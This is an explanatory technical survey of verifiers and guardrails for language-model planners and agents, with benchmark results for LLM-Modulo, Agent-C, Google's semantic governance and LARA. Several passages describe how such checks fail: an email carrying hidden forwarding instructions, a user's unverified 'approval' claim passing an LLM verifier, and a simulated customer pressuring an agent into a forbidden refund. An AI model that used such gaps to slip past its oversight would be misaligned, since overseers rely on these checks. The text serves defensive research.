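Self-checking made results worse on three of the four problems, largely because GPT-4 rejected correct answers and then replaced them with wrong ones. In a separate test of its verdicts, it rejected 113 of 118 correct colourings and 100 of 103 valid plans in Mystery Blocksworld. It did much better in ordinary Blocksworld, where self-checking helped almost as much as a pass-or-fail verdict from the program.

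GPT-4 is now a very old model, but Nguyen's 2026 workshop paper, *VerAct*, still finds problems with language-model checks. In 28,080 episodes with four language models, having language models verify actions lowered performance by 41%, which Nguyen attributes to confusion about time (62.9%) and arithmetic errors (33.5%). Ordinary programs handle dates and sums reliably. Agents checked by a symbolic program succeeded 80.1% of the time and never broke a constraint, while guardrails that relied on generated code reached only 15.4% success.

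If an experiment counts violations with the same rules that the verifier enforces, a correct program will always score zero. The success rate is more informative than the violation count, because a verifier could avoid every violation by blocking everything.

*Guardian Angels in the Wild*, also from 2026, tested whole plans for everyday tasks involving devices such as self-driving cars and insulin pumps. Its 200 scenarios include simulators that check each plan before the agent carries it out. If a plan is unsafe, the agent gets a limited number of chances to repair it. If the repairs fail, the system falls back on a safe response. Leading language models planned well in easy and medium scenarios but much worse in hard ones with several devices. When language models were used as judges, their ratings matched human ratings of plans for easy tasks but were consistently too high in hard, safety-critical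 scenarios.

As a verifier, GPT-4 erred mainly by rejecting too much, whereas these judges approved too much. An engineer therefore can't assume that a language-model verifier will err on the safe side. Whether it rejects or approves too much may depend on the model, the task and the wording of the instructions, so each new combination needs its own test.

*CLI-Universe* (2026) offers some evidence about more recent models, though on agents that work in a computer terminal. The study used GPT-5.4 to classify failed attempts by main cause. Poor checking was the largest category for Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.3-Codex, GLM-5 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, at 47% to 60% of failures. It included stopping too early, checking nothing and running checks too shallow to find the error. These are shares of failures, so they don't show how often the models checked badly overall. A model asked only to judge someone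 else's plan might do better.

One simple precaution when a language model judges plans is to withhold the planner's arguments, so that a persuasive account of a dangerous plan can't influence the verdict. In the robot system of *Safe Task Completion via Graph-Based Planning for LLM-Powered Robots* (2026), the planner explains how its plan avoids each harm, but the judge never receives the explanation.

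### Why an error rate means little by itself

Suppose a verifier accepts 5% of violating plans and 90% of compliant ones. Whether that is good enough depends on how often the planner breaks the limit. If half of 2,000 proposals violate it, the verifier accepts 50 violating plans and 900 compliant ones, so about 5% of accepted plans break the limit. If 95% of the proposals violate it, the same verifier accepts 95 violating plans and 90 compliant ones, so about 51% of accepted plans break the limit.

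In general, if v is the planner's violation rate, a the false acceptance rate and r the false rejection rate, the share of accepted plans that violate the limit is

va / (va + (1 − v)(1 − r)).

The table shows what the same hypothetical verifier would do with 10,000 plans from planners with different violation rates. Two of the rates come from the travel tests described earlier.

| Violation rate | Violating plans accepted | Compliant plans accepted | Share of accepted plans that violate |
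|---|---|---|---|
| 5.3% (GPT-5.6) | 27 | 8,523 | 0.3% |
| 50% | 250 | 4,500 | 5% |
| 56.7% (Qwen3-Next-80B) | 284 | 3,897 | 7% |
| 95% | 475 | 450 | 51% |

With the worst of these planners, a verifier would have to accept fewer than about 1 in 2,000 violating plans to keep violations below 1% of accepted plans. If a task is impossible within the limit, every proposed plan violates it, so any plan the verifier accepts does too, however low the verifier's error rate. Only a sound verifier avoids this problem, because it never accepts a violating plan from any planner.

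GPT-4 shows the same effect in real data when used as a verifier. In Mystery Blocksworld, Stechly and colleagues found that it accepted only 2 of 397 invalid plans, a false acceptance rate of 0.5%. But it accepted only 3 of the 103 valid ones, so two of the five plans it approved were invalid. In ordinary Blocksworld, 64 of the 195 plans it approved were invalid, or about a third. In graph colouring, 25 of its 30 approved answers were wrong.

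The calculation assumes that the verifier's error rates are fixed, which is probably too optimistic. On hard tasks, planners break more limits, and the judges in *Guardian Angels in the Wild* were also more lenient toward bad plans. An engineer who measures error rates on plans for easy tasks may therefore underestimate the risk for both reasons.

A second verifier can help if its mistakes are unrelated to those of the first. If two such verifiers with the error rates above must both accept a plan, 0.25% of violating plans and 81% of compliant ones pass. For the planner that violates 95% of the time, this lowers the share of violations among accepted plans from 51% to about 6%. Two copies of the same language model would probably make many of the same mistakes, so the second would help much less.

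### Google's check on single tool calls

Google Cloud offers a language-model verifier called semantic governance policies. It launched in preview on November 20, 2026, according to *Google Adds a Safety Check That Reads Every AI Agent Action* (Faisal, 2026). An administrator writes rules in plain English, such as a ban on automatic refunds above $75.

Google Cloud's *Semantic governance overview* describes a gateway that intercepts each tool call the agent's model proposes and sends it to a language model, along with the rules, the user's request, the available tools and the conversation so far. The language model judges whether the call follows the rules and matches the user's request. If the call fails either test, the gateway removes it and returns an explanation. Under the refund rule, the agent could not refund an $89 order.

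Checking the user's intent is useful against attacks that are hard to anticipate in a fixed rule. For example, an email might contain hidden instructions to forward all incoming mail to a stranger. The agent may have permission to send email, but the verifier can reject the forwarding because the user never asked for it.

According to Google Cloud's *Best practices*, the verifier intervenes only when the model proposes to use a tool, not while the user and the agent discuss a plan. Like other per-action checks, it may therefore catch an overspent budget only after the agent has made most of the bookings. To catch it even then, the language model has to find the earlier prices in the conversation and add them up.

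The verifier also depends on what people say in the conversation. In another of Google's examples, a rule forbids marketing campaigns without a manager's approval. The user writes that a vice president has approved the $50,000 budget, and the verifier allows the campaign. It doesn't check the claim with the vice president or against a separate record, so a false claim would presumably have passed too. A program connected to the company's approval system could check whether the approval exists.

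Each check costs money and takes time. A sample log entry in Google Cloud's *Configure semantic governance policies* shows 1,859 tokens for one refund check, nearly all of them input. At that rate, an agent making 50 tool calls would use about 93,000 tokens on verification. The verifier also can't check streamed responses, which arrive piece by piece as the model writes them.

According to Faisal, Google acknowledges that the verdicts can vary and plans to test the system on AgentDojo, a public security benchmark. Meanwhile, companies can use a dry-run mode that logs each verdict but blocks nothing. Staff can then label a random sample of the logged calls by hand to estimate the verifier's false acceptance and false denial rates, as well as the agent's violation rate. The sample needs to include allowed calls because reviewing only the denied ones would miss every false acceptance.

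Google advises administrators to give exact limits, such as a maximum of 72 hours for renting a server, and to use the tool's own parameter names. It warns against phrases like "too expensive" or "a reasonable amount of time". But a short program could check the 72-hour limit in milliseconds and never get the comparison wrong. The language model is easier to set up because it needs no code, but a program is the better choice for a hard numerical limit. Companies can use both kinds of check together. In Databricks' *Service policies*, a custom policy can be either a function written in SQL, a database language, or a language-model judge with criteria in plain English.

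## Connecting the verifier to the planner's search

A price check can run after the travel agent has finished its list of bookings, while the agent is choosing a hotel, or as it writes the command that buys a flight. Engineers mostly choose among four arrangements: filtering finished plans, sending rejected plans back with reasons, using the verifier's score to steer a search through partial plans, and blocking forbidden steps as the planner writes them. Checking earlier can avoid wasted work, but it requires the verifier to judge unfinished plans.

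### Filtering finished plans

In the simplest arrangement, the planner writes several complete plans for the same request, the verifier passes or fails each one, and the system returns one that passes. If the verifier gives scores instead, the system can draw N plans and keep the one with the highest score, which is called *best-of-N selection*. Enforcing a hard constraint also requires a minimum passing score, because the best of ten itineraries may still be over budget at $2,300. When no plan passes, the system has to refuse, ask the user to relax the limit, or hand the task to a person.

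If each proposal complies with probability p, and the proposals are independent, the chance that at least one of N complies is

1 − (1 − p)ᴺ.

With p = 5%, 20 tries give a 64% chance of at least one compliant plan, and 60 tries give about 95%.

Real retries usually do worse than the formula predicts. The same model reads the same request each time, so if it misunderstands a rule once, it will probably misunderstand it again. If the model is set to always pick the most likely next word, retrying with the same prompt produces nearly the same plan. Compliance can also vary widely between tasks, even when it averages 5%. Suppose a planner complies 10% of the time on half of its tasks and never on the other half. Twenty tries then succeed on 44% of the tasks, and more tries can never raise that above 50%. Such differences can only lower the success rate of plain retries, so the formula gives an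 upper limit for them. A system that exceeds this limit must be using rejections for more than triggering another try.

### Sending rejected plans back with reasons

The usual way to get more out of a rejection is to tell the planner what was wrong. Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, proposed LLM-Modulo, a generate-and-test loop in which several verifiers each check a different kind of rule. Gundawar, Valmeekam and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Planning with Compound LLM Architectures*, ran it as follows:

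1. A program turns the request into a prompt, with the relevant data and an example of the required format.
2. The planner writes a complete plan.
3. A format checker tests whether a program can read the plan. If it can't, the loop skips to step 5.
4. The other verifiers check the plan. If they all accept it, the system returns the plan and stops.
5. A controller combines the error reports into one message, adds the original request and the rejected plan, and sends everything to the planner. The loop returns to step 2.
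6. If ten rounds pass without an accepted plan, the system stops and returns nothing.

In one of Gundawar and colleagues' examples, GPT-4o-mini planned a three-day trip to Myrtle Beach. The message from step 5 reported that the accommodation broke the minimum-nights rule and that the breakfast on day 3 was not in the data. The original proposal also allows verifiers of soft constraints, such as style, and these can be language models. Only the verifiers of hard constraints must accept a plan before the system returns it.

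The loop returns a plan only in step 4, after every hard verifier has accepted it, so if the verifiers are sound, every returned plan follows the written rules. But the loop doesn't ensure that step 2 produces a compliant plan. If the planner wrote random text, any plan returned would still follow the rules, but the loop would almost never return one.

Kambhampati and colleagues report an example of this from earlier work with the validator VAL in the loop. The system reached a valid plan on 82% of problems in Blocksworld and 70% in Logistics, a package-delivery domain, but on only about 10% in Mystery Blocksworld, where the names are disguised. VAL provided the same guarantee in all three domains, so the success rates differed because of the plans the model could generate.

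This arrangement requires a verifier that can output the reason for its verdict. A program that simulates the plan can identify the step that failed, whereas a trained scorer that outputs 0.3 gives the planner little information about what to change. The explanation doesn't have to be complete, though. When Gundawar and colleagues tested GPT-4o-mini on scheduling meetings, it did worse when the feedback was only a rejection than when it included reasons, but a single reason worked about as well as a full list.

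Other changes to the loop also helped. Asking GPT-4o-mini for several solutions in each round raised its success on the same scheduling tasks from 61.6% to 87.4%, but required many more proposals. In travel planning, the researchers deleted rejected hotels from the data so the planner could not choose them again. This raised GPT-4o's success from 21.1% to 36.1% but barely changed GPT-4o-mini's.

Even accurate feedback does not always lead to a working plan. In *Governance Records as Supervision* (2026), a study of repairing structured workflows, specific error reports were sometimes enough to fix a plan that was almost right, but not reliably.

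### What the loop added in 2024

Gundawar and colleagues tested three models on two sets of travel tasks and one of scheduling tasks. In TravelPlanner, the model must produce a full itinerary with flights, hotels, meals and a budget. In trip planning, it must order visits to three to ten cities, using only direct flights and staying a set number of days in each. In calendar scheduling, it must find a time when everyone is free. The table gives the percentage of tasks solved, first by the model alone and then with up to ten rounds of LLM-Modulo.

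| Planner | TravelPlanner | Trip planning | Calendar scheduling |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 2.8 → 15.0 | 6.2 → 12.1 | 36.9 → 61.6 |
| GPT-4o | 8.3 → 23.9 | 3.4 → 40.0 | 56.1 → 83.3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4.4 → 25.0 | 39.4 → 47.0 | 72.9 → 88.8 |

The verifiers were the benchmarks' own scoring programs, so every plan the loop returned counted as correct. The second figure in each cell is therefore the share of tasks for which the loop returned a plan. With GPT-4o on TravelPlanner, the loop returned no plan for 76% of tasks. On the 200 trip-planning tasks with ten cities, GPT-4o-mini never found a valid plan, with or without the loop.

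Ten independent tries at GPT-4o-mini's initial success rate on trip planning would solve 47% of tasks, which is the ceiling for plain retries, but the model solved 12%. GPT-4o had a lower initial success rate and a ceiling of 29%, yet it solved 40%. The error reports must have helped it, perhaps by correcting a mistake it made on most first attempts.

In *Planning in Strawberry Fields*, Valmeekam, Stechly and colleagues (2024) then put OpenAI's early reasoning model o1-preview into the same kind of loop. They stopped each test after ten rounds, or earlier if progress levelled off or the bill grew too large. The "ceiling" column applies the formula for independent tries to the number of rounds and the model's success rate without the verifier.

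| Tasks | Alone | With verifier | Rounds | Ceiling for plain retries | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld, plans of 20 or more steps | 23.6% | 98.2% | 7 | 85% | $52 → $139 |
| Sokoban | 12.7% | 43.6% | 7 | 61% | $43 → $203 |
| Graph colouring, 20 points | 64% | 94% | 10 | over 99% | $27 → $56 |
| TravelPlanner | 10% | 65% | 10 | 65% | $68 → $432 |
| Trip planning, ten cities | 4% | 15.5% | 4 | 15% | $131 → $535 |

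The loop's strongest result was in Blocksworld, where o1-preview clearly beat the ceiling for plain retries. On the two travel tasks it only matched the ceiling, which is hard to interpret. Either the feedback helped on problems that plain retries would have kept failing, or the problems were about equally hard and plain retries would have done as well. The smaller o1-mini's result on TravelPlanner is clearer, because its score rose from 1.7% to 41.1% when plain retries could have reached at most about 15%. In Sokoban, however, o1-mini gained less than two points.

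A cheap planner in a loop with a verifier can also perform as well as a better planner without one. GPT-4o-mini solved 97% of the calendar tasks in up to 50 rounds for $2.48, while o1-mini alone solved 94% for $2.70.

### Whether a verifier still helps current models

Some of these tasks have since become easy. *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (La Malfa, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) compared newer models working alone with a system in which the model writes the problem in PDDL and a conventional program finds the plan. Reports from a validator then guide up to four rounds of repair. The figures are percentages of tasks solved, first by the model alone and then with the system.

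| Tasks | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Calendar scheduling | 82.9 → 85.3 | 93.0 → 93.0 |
| Trip planning | 5.3 → 3.3 | 98.4 → 98.0 |
| Depots | 21.3 → 90.0 | 99.2 → 99.0 |
| Logistics | 49.3 → 100 | 96.8 → 97.5 |
| Mystery Blocksworld | 33.3 → 100 | 97.0 → 97.3 |

Gemini 3 Flash alone did better on trip planning and calendar scheduling than any of Gundawar and colleagues' three models with ten rounds of LLM-Modulo, and adding the extra components did not improve its results. GPT-5.4 improved greatly on the three puzzle domains, but much of the gain probably came from the conventional planning program, so the result doesn't show what a validator would add by itself.

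GPT-5.4 scored 5.3% on trip planning, which seems surprisingly low given Gemini's 98.4%. The low score may partly reflect the scoring method, because La Malfa and colleagues had GPT-5-mini compare each answer with a reference answer, and they warn that language-model judges are brittle.

Language models still struggle with travel planning that involves many requirements. On Qi and colleagues' travel tasks, GPT-5.6 on its own met every requirement in only 46.2% of the 533 solvable cases. *LiveGeo* (2026), which tests agents on geographic tasks, found that Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3.7 Flash correctly judged whether a journey was feasible 97.1% of the time, but their proposed routes passed most checks only about 19–21% of the time. These models produce many plans that a verifier could reject, though neither study measured how often a rejection would lead to a better plan.

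Scores for current models alone on TravelPlanner don't appear to be public, but results with an older model show how much depends on the rest of the system. *TriFlow* (2025) used GPT-4o and solved 91.1% of the same 180 TravelPlanner tasks on which LLM-Modulo had solved 23.9%. It retrieves the data, builds the itinerary and refines it in separate stages, with at most eight rounds of refinement. Both systems checked plans, so the difference must come largely from how they helped the planner propose good ones.

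Researchers still use generate-and-test loops with the newest models. In *How Should Planning Agents ReSHAPE Their Search Space?* (2026), Gemini 3.6 Flash and GPT-6 Luna check candidate plans against a set of rules and can submit up to five of them, within 50 model calls and 30 minutes. The system returns the first plan that passes, even if a later one might have been better.

A planner that succeeds on 98% of tasks still violates a limit on 1 in 50. Adding a sound verifier to such a planner produces few extra successes, but it turns those failures into refusals or further attempts, which is worthwhile when a violation has serious consequences.

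### Guiding a tree search

Filtering and revision start only once a plan is complete, while a tree search evaluates partial plans and extends those that look promising. In a common version, the system takes the highest-scoring partial plan, asks the planner for several possible next steps, and has it complete trial plans from each step. The verifier scores the trial plans, and each step receives the best score among its trials. The search then continues from the partial plan that now scores highest.

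Scoring partial plans directly takes less computation but requires a more capable verifier. Suppose the Lisbon agent has chosen a $900 outbound flight and an $800 hotel. The total of $1,700 is within the $2,000 cap, so a verifier that only sums the costs so far would let the search continue. But if the cheapest flight home costs $450, no completion of this plan can comply. To reject the plan at this point, the verifier must add a lower bound on the remaining costs to the running total. With rules that require something to happen eventually, the verifier may instead reject a plan too early, because a plan that doesn't yet include a flight home may only be incomplete.

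*When is Tree Search Useful for LLM Planning?* (Chen, White and colleagues, 2024) examines how accurate the score has to be by comparing tree search with filtering and with repeated revision. The planner was CodeLlama-13B, a small, long-outdated open model, and the tasks were writing database queries and solving school mathematics problems with short programs.

The researchers built artificial verifiers that had access to the right answer but reversed their score on a chosen share of judgements. When the verifier's accuracy was 80% or less, tree search did worse than the two simpler methods, filtering and revision. Its results rose sharply at 90%, where it began to beat them. Revision usually did no better than filtering until the verifier was perfect.

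Real language-model verifiers fell short of this. When given one correct and one incorrect database query, GPT-4-Turbo scored the correct one higher about 76% of the time. The best results came from verifiers that were also told whether a query ran and what it returned. With the strongest of these, a fine-tuned CodeLlama-13B, filtering solved 70.3% of one set of database questions, revision 68.0% and tree search 67.5%. Tree search was also at least 10 to 20 times slower. On a harder set of questions, with verifiers that couldn't run the queries, filtering took 17 to 24 seconds per question and tree search took 296 to 405.

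Part of the reason is that a longer search gives a faulty verifier more chances to cause errors. Chen and colleagues examined 37 questions that filtering got right and revision got wrong. In 15 of them, revision had already found the correct query, but the verifier gave a later, wrong query a higher score. A system that stops at the first plan to pass a sound check can't lose a compliant plan in this way.

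The 90% threshold probably won't carry over exactly to other planners or tasks. Chen and colleagues tested whether answers were correct, not whether plans stayed within a limit, and their artificial verifiers made errors at random, whereas real ones tend to repeat the same mistakes. *When LLM Meets Tree Search*, a later survey by Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026), supports the general point, concluding that tree search works best when finished answers can be checked reliably, such as with unit tests for code.

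Tree search also needs a rule for what to do when no plan passes. Chen and colleagues' version returns the first complete plan it finds, so it can return a bad plan even when the score is low. For a hard constraint, engineers should add a sound check at the end and use the score only to decide where to search.

### Blocking forbidden steps as the planner writes them

A language model writes text in small pieces called tokens, choosing each from a list of options with different probabilities. *Constrained decoding* removes some options before the model chooses. If an agent is not allowed to cancel tickets, the system can prevent it from writing the name of the cancellation tool.

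The verifier has to be fast and work on unfinished plans. It should also look ahead, because a series of permitted steps can lead to a position where every next step is forbidden. The system must then go back, report an error or stop.

For travel plans, *State-Centric Decision Process* (2026) restricts choices at a higher level than single tokens. The system chooses transport and hotels first, then meals and attractions. It filters the options before each choice and keeps a running total of costs, using the same arithmetic as TravelPlanner's official checker, so the remaining budget is known at every choice.

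*TAPE* (Jeong, Kim and Lee, 2026) combines blocking with a search over complete plans. The planner proposes several plans, and the system merges them into a graph wherever two plans reach the same situation. A solver then looks for a path through the graph that stays within the limits. The solver can therefore reuse parts of plans that a filter would reject. If one Lisbon itinerary has cheap flights and an expensive hotel, and another has the reverse, the solver can combine the cheap flights from the first with the cheap hotel from the second.

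During execution, constrained decoding allows only the next action on the chosen path, and the system plans again if an action has an unexpected result. On tasks with added limits, such as action or tool budgets, this raised the success rate in the hard settings by an average of 21 percentage points. But the solver relies on the language model's predictions of how much of the budget each action will use, so a path that appears to stay within budget may still exceed it.

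### Agent-C

*Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) provides the most detailed test of blocking. Its system, Agent-C, works on one action at a time as the agent carries out its task. It blocks forbidden tool calls and has the agent write compliant ones instead.

An engineer writes rules about the order of calls and the data in them. For example, before an agent opens a customer's order, it must have successfully looked up the customer by email, and the order must belong to that customer. A similar rule would stop the airline's agent from changing Ben's flight after confirming only Ana's identity.

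When the model writes a tool call, Agent-C adds it to the record of earlier calls and reads any data the rules refer to, such as who owns the order. An automated theorem prover then checks whether the extended record could still be part of a run that satisfies every rule. If so, the call goes ahead. If not, or if the prover reaches no answer, Agent-C discards the call and the model writes another. After a set number of failures, Agent-C inserts a call that changes nothing and tells the model what may have gone wrong. The agent can then try something else, but it may not recover.

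Kamath and colleagues prove that if the record complies before Agent-C allows a call, it still complies afterwards. The guarantee does not fully cover rules that require the agent to do something later. For example, if an agent must close every file it opens, Agent-C lets it open a file because it could still close the file later. If the agent then tries to finish without doing so, Agent-C ends the run with an error, but it cannot make the agent close the file. The proof also assumes that no other program changes the data while the agent is working.

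The researchers tested Agent-C on 115 retail and 50 airline tasks from τ-bench, a benchmark in which a language model plays a customer. The planners were three sizes of Qwen3, an open model, along with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5, both since superseded. For the Qwen3 models, they compared Agent-C with AgentSpec, the rule system described earlier; DynaGuard, a small language model that judges each call against the written policy; and no guard. For the two closed models, they compared it only with no guard. The table shows the percentage of runs that kept every rule and, after the slash, the safe success rate.

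| Planner | Guard | Retail | Airline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | None | 37.7 / 25.5 | 35.3 / 17.3 |
| Qwen3-32B | DynaGuard | 77.1 / 9.6 | 69.4 / 17.0 |
| Qwen3-32B | AgentSpec | 84.1 / 37.4 | 79.3 / 38.7 |
| Qwen3-32B | Agent-C | 100 / 53.3 | 100 / 35.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | None | 93.0 / 76.5 | 70.0 / 42.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Agent-C | 100 / 80.5 | 100 / 43.5 |
| GPT-5 | None | 91.9 / 71.0 | 71.3 / 38.0 |
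| GPT-5 | Agent-C | 100 / 73.6 | 100 / 42.8 |

Full compliance is expected from a correct program, but safe success also rose. A run that completes a task but breaks a rule counts as a failure, so requiring the agent to identify the customer first can turn some of those failures into successes. Agent-C had the highest safe success rate for all five planners in both domains, except with Qwen3-32B on airline tasks, where AgentSpec did better. The gains were modest for the strongest models. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved by less than one task in 50 on airline tasks.

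Agent-C made a larger difference when the simulated customer tried to get the agent to break a rule. In 17 such retail tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.5 without a guard completed the harmful request 29% of the time. In one case, it tried to refund a credit card purchase to the customer's PayPal account, which the policy in its prompt forbade. With Agent-C, no planner completed a harmful request in either domain.

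The comparison with AgentSpec doesn't isolate the effect of blocking, because Agent-C's rules can also refer to data that AgentSpec's rules cannot, such as the original payment method. A separate experiment with Qwen3-8B comes closer, because both versions used the same rules and reached full compliance. One version went back to the faulty part of a call and continued from there, while the other discarded the whole call and prompted the model again. Going back gave a safe success rate of 42.1% on retail tasks, against 36.5% for starting over, and 39.3% against 36.7% on airline tasks. It also reduced the amount of text the model had to write by 40% and 54%, respectively.

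Going back within a call requires access to the model's token probabilities, which commercial providers don't fully expose. With Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5, Agent-C therefore had to prompt the model again after each rejected call. The checks take time even with an open model. Qwen3-32B averaged 480 seconds per ordinary task with Agent-C and 333 seconds without a guard.

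## Setting the weight of a constraint against the task

Best-of-N selection and tree search both need a single score for each plan, but a plan can do well on the task and badly on the constraint. The usual way to combine the two is

r − λc,

where r is the plan's task score, c is its constraint cost and λ is the *constraint weight*. The constraint cost measures how much a plan uses up or breaks a limit. It might be the dollars spent, the number of forbidden steps or a trained model's estimate of harm. The weight acts as a price. If c counts hundreds of dollars and λ is 2, an itinerary that costs $100 more has to score more than 2 points higher on the task to win.

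### Why a weight can't replace a cap

An engineer can set a *cost budget*, τ, the largest constraint cost allowed, instead of a weight. The budget can apply to each plan or to the average over many plans. A traveler with $2,000 in the bank needs a cap on each plan. A company that books 500 trips a year may only need the average to stay at or below $2,000, so a $2,300 trip is acceptable if another trip costs $1,700.

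A weighted score can fail to find the best plan under a cap, as three candidate plans show.

| Plan | Task score r | Cost c | Weighted score at λ = 0.5 | At λ = 5/6 | At λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 6 | 7 | 5 | 4 |
| B | 7 | 3 | 5.5 | 4.5 | 4 |
| C | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

With a cap of 3 on each plan, B is best because A exceeds the cap and C does worse on the task. But B does not win at any value of the weight λ, because it beats A only if λ is above 1 and beats C only if λ is below 2/3. The winner is A when λ is below 5/6 and C when it is above.

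Picking A or C at random with equal odds gives an average cost of 3 and an average task score of 7.5, which beats B's score of 7 at the same cost. This mixture is the best solution if the budget applies to the average, but it breaks the cap half the time if the budget applies to each plan. A weighted score can only select plans that no such mixture beats. If B had a task score of 8, the weighted score would select it for every λ between 2/3 and 1.

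One remedy is to penalize only the amount above the cap. The excess is then 3 for A and 0 for B and C, so B ranks first once λ is above 1. More generally, if task scores differ by at most R and every violation exceeds the cap by at least m, any λ above R/m ranks every compliant plan above every violating one. For itineraries scored from 0 to 100 and priced in whole dollars, a weight of 101 points per dollar over the cap is enough. But if the user has marked the cap as hard, it is simpler to discard the plans that break it and rank the rest by r.

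A very large weight is riskier when the size of a violation is an estimate. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) describes training a language model with a penalty for harmful answers. When the weight varied between 3 and 10 during training, only about half of the unsafe answers to jailbreak prompts, which try to trick a model into misbehaving, moved below the safety threshold. With a fixed weight of 30, all of them did, but the penalty also applied to answers that were safe by a small margin, and many answers became much less helpful.

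### How LARA calculates the weight

Engineers often choose the constraint's weight, λ, by trial and error. *SafeDojo* (2026), a study of robot training, warns that with a fixed penalty, the balance between task and safety is sensitive to this choice. In *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*, Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) instead set a cost budget and calculate the weight that meets it. Their method, LARA, leaves the language model unchanged.

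For a request x, the model normally produces a complete response y with probability π_ref(y | x). LARA looks for a new distribution π that solves this problem:

maximize E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref), subject to E[c(x, y)] ≤ τ.

E is the average over requests and responses. KL measures how far the new distribution is from the model's usual one, and β sets how strongly to penalize that difference. Without the KL term, the solution could consist entirely of odd responses that happen to score well.

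The next step is to give the constraint a price. Adding λ(τ − E[c]) to the objective rewards a distribution for staying under the budget and penalizes it for going over. For any fixed λ, the best distribution then has an exact formula:

π_λ(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x) · exp((r(x, y) − λc(x, y)) / β).

Each response keeps its usual probability, multiplied by a factor that grows with its weighted score. Substituting this formula into the objective gives the *dual function*, which depends only on λ:

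g(λ) = β · E_x[log E_{y∼π_ref} exp((r − λc) / β)] + λτ.

The right weight is the one that minimizes g. This turns a search over all possible distributions into a search for a single number. It works if at least one distribution has an average cost strictly below τ.

The slope of g at λ is τ minus the average cost under π_λ. The slope changes with λ at a rate equal to the variance of the cost, averaged over requests and divided by β. Since a variance can't be negative, the slope never falls as λ rises, so the average cost never rises. Intuitively, raising λ makes high-cost responses less likely relative to low-cost ones.

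Binary search can therefore find λ. For the same three plans, with a budget of 3, β = 1 and equal starting probabilities, the search runs between 0 and 2.

| λ | Chance of A | Chance of B | Chance of C | Average cost | Next move |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21% | 21% | 58% | 1.91 | Lower λ |
| 0.5 | 74% | 16% | 10% | 4.91 | Raise λ |
| 0.75 | 48% | 23% | 29% | 3.57 | Raise λ |
| 0.875 | 34% | 23% | 43% | 2.71 | Lower λ |

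The search converges to λ = 5/6, where the average cost is exactly 3. Even with this perfectly calibrated weight, the system chooses A 38% of the time, and each of those plans would break a cap of 3 applied to individual plans. If the average cost is within the budget at λ = 0, no penalty is needed and the search stops there.

Nobody can average over every possible request, so Chittepu and colleagues sampled 2,000 prompts, generated 20 responses to each and ran the search on those. They then repeated the search on 10,000 random resamples of the data and, to be cautious, took the 97.5th percentile of the resulting weights. This took about two minutes once they had the responses.

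### What LARA does and doesn't guarantee

The guarantee limits only the average cost, so a few responses can be very harmful if many others are harmless. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI for robots, makes the same point about Lagrangian methods, the family that includes LARA. These methods don't guarantee that each run is safe, and errors in sampling or approximation can push even the average over the budget.

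The proof also applies only to a system that samples complete responses from π_λ. Best-of-N selection, which Chittepu and colleagues used in their main tests, keeps the response with the highest weighted score instead. They treat the guarantee as covering this case, but strictly speaking the proof doesn't. It is still true that a higher weight can't raise the cost. Suppose that P wins at weight λ₁ and Q wins at a higher weight λ₂, with the same candidates. Then

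r_P − λ₁c_P ≥ r_Q − λ₁c_Q and r_Q − λ₂c_Q ≥ r_P − λ₂c_P.

Adding the two inequalities gives (λ₂ − λ₁)(c_P − c_Q) ≥ 0, so Q's cost is no higher than P's. But the cost can jump as the weight changes. If A, B and C are always the candidates, the average cost is 6 just below λ = 5/6 and 0 just above it, and no weight gives an average of 3. Across thousands of different requests, the jumps happen at different weights, so the average changes more smoothly.

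Chittepu and colleagues call LARA a heuristic when a system uses the weighted score to choose each token. The exact formula would require averaging over every possible continuation, which is far too much computation.

The calibration also assumes that future requests resemble the sampled ones. A weight that an airline calibrated on ordinary bookings could be too low during a strike, when most available itineraries are expensive. Choosing a weight near the top of the resampled results allows for some mismatch, but Chittepu and colleagues don't prove how much.

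They do prove that the estimated weight approaches the correct one as the numbers of prompts and responses grow, but the bound on the error is very loose. Even if β and the limits on task scores, costs and weights are all 1, the part of the bound that depends on having 20 responses per prompt is about 345, although no two costs can then differ by more than 2. The evidence that 20 responses are enough therefore comes from the experiments.

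### LARA's results on chatbot responses

Chittepu and colleagues tested LARA on Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen-2.5-3B, two small open models, with prompts from BeaverTails, a dataset for studying harmful answers. One trained model scored helpfulness and another scored harm. The table shows Llama's results with best-of-20 selection as they tightened the budget. A lower harm score, or cost, means a less harmful response, and the score can be negative.

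| Cost budget τ | Calculated weight λ | Average cost |
|---|---|---|
| −3.00 | 0 | −3.503 |
| −3.50 | 0.066 | −3.641 |
| −3.75 | 0.266 | −3.887 |
| −4.00 | 0.605 | −4.131 |
| −4.25 | 1.662 | −4.376 |
| −4.50 | 17.373 | −4.519 |
| −5.00 | No solution | – |

The average cost stayed within every budget that the model could meet. Near the limit of what the model could do, tightening the budget from −4.25 to −4.50 took a weight ten times as large and lowered the average cost by only 0.14. Such a sudden rise in the weight is a sign that the model rarely produces outputs within the budget, and that a better planner would help more than a higher penalty.

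The budgets are hard to interpret because a harm score, unlike a budget of $2,000, has no meaning outside the system. Chittepu and colleagues used budgets of −4 for Llama and 0.8 for Qwen in their main tests, because Llama's usual answers already scored as less harmful.

They then compared LARA with other methods on 1,024 prompts. Under two separate scoring models, best-of-20 with the calculated weight of 0.6 produced answers that were more helpful than those from the retraining method SafeDPO and about as harmless. Raising the weight to 2.0 reduced helpfulness for little gain in safety. Safe-RLHF, another retraining method, gave the best balance overall.

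GPT-4o-mini, which rated the same answers from 1 to 10, gave nearly the same ratings at weights of 0, 0.6 and 2.0. Chittepu and colleagues say this is because the judge tends to merge helpfulness and harmlessness into one impression of quality. Its ratings for the two had a correlation of 0.73, compared with 0.13 for the scoring models. That is plausible, but a less favorable explanation is that the weight may have mostly changed features that only the scoring models detect.

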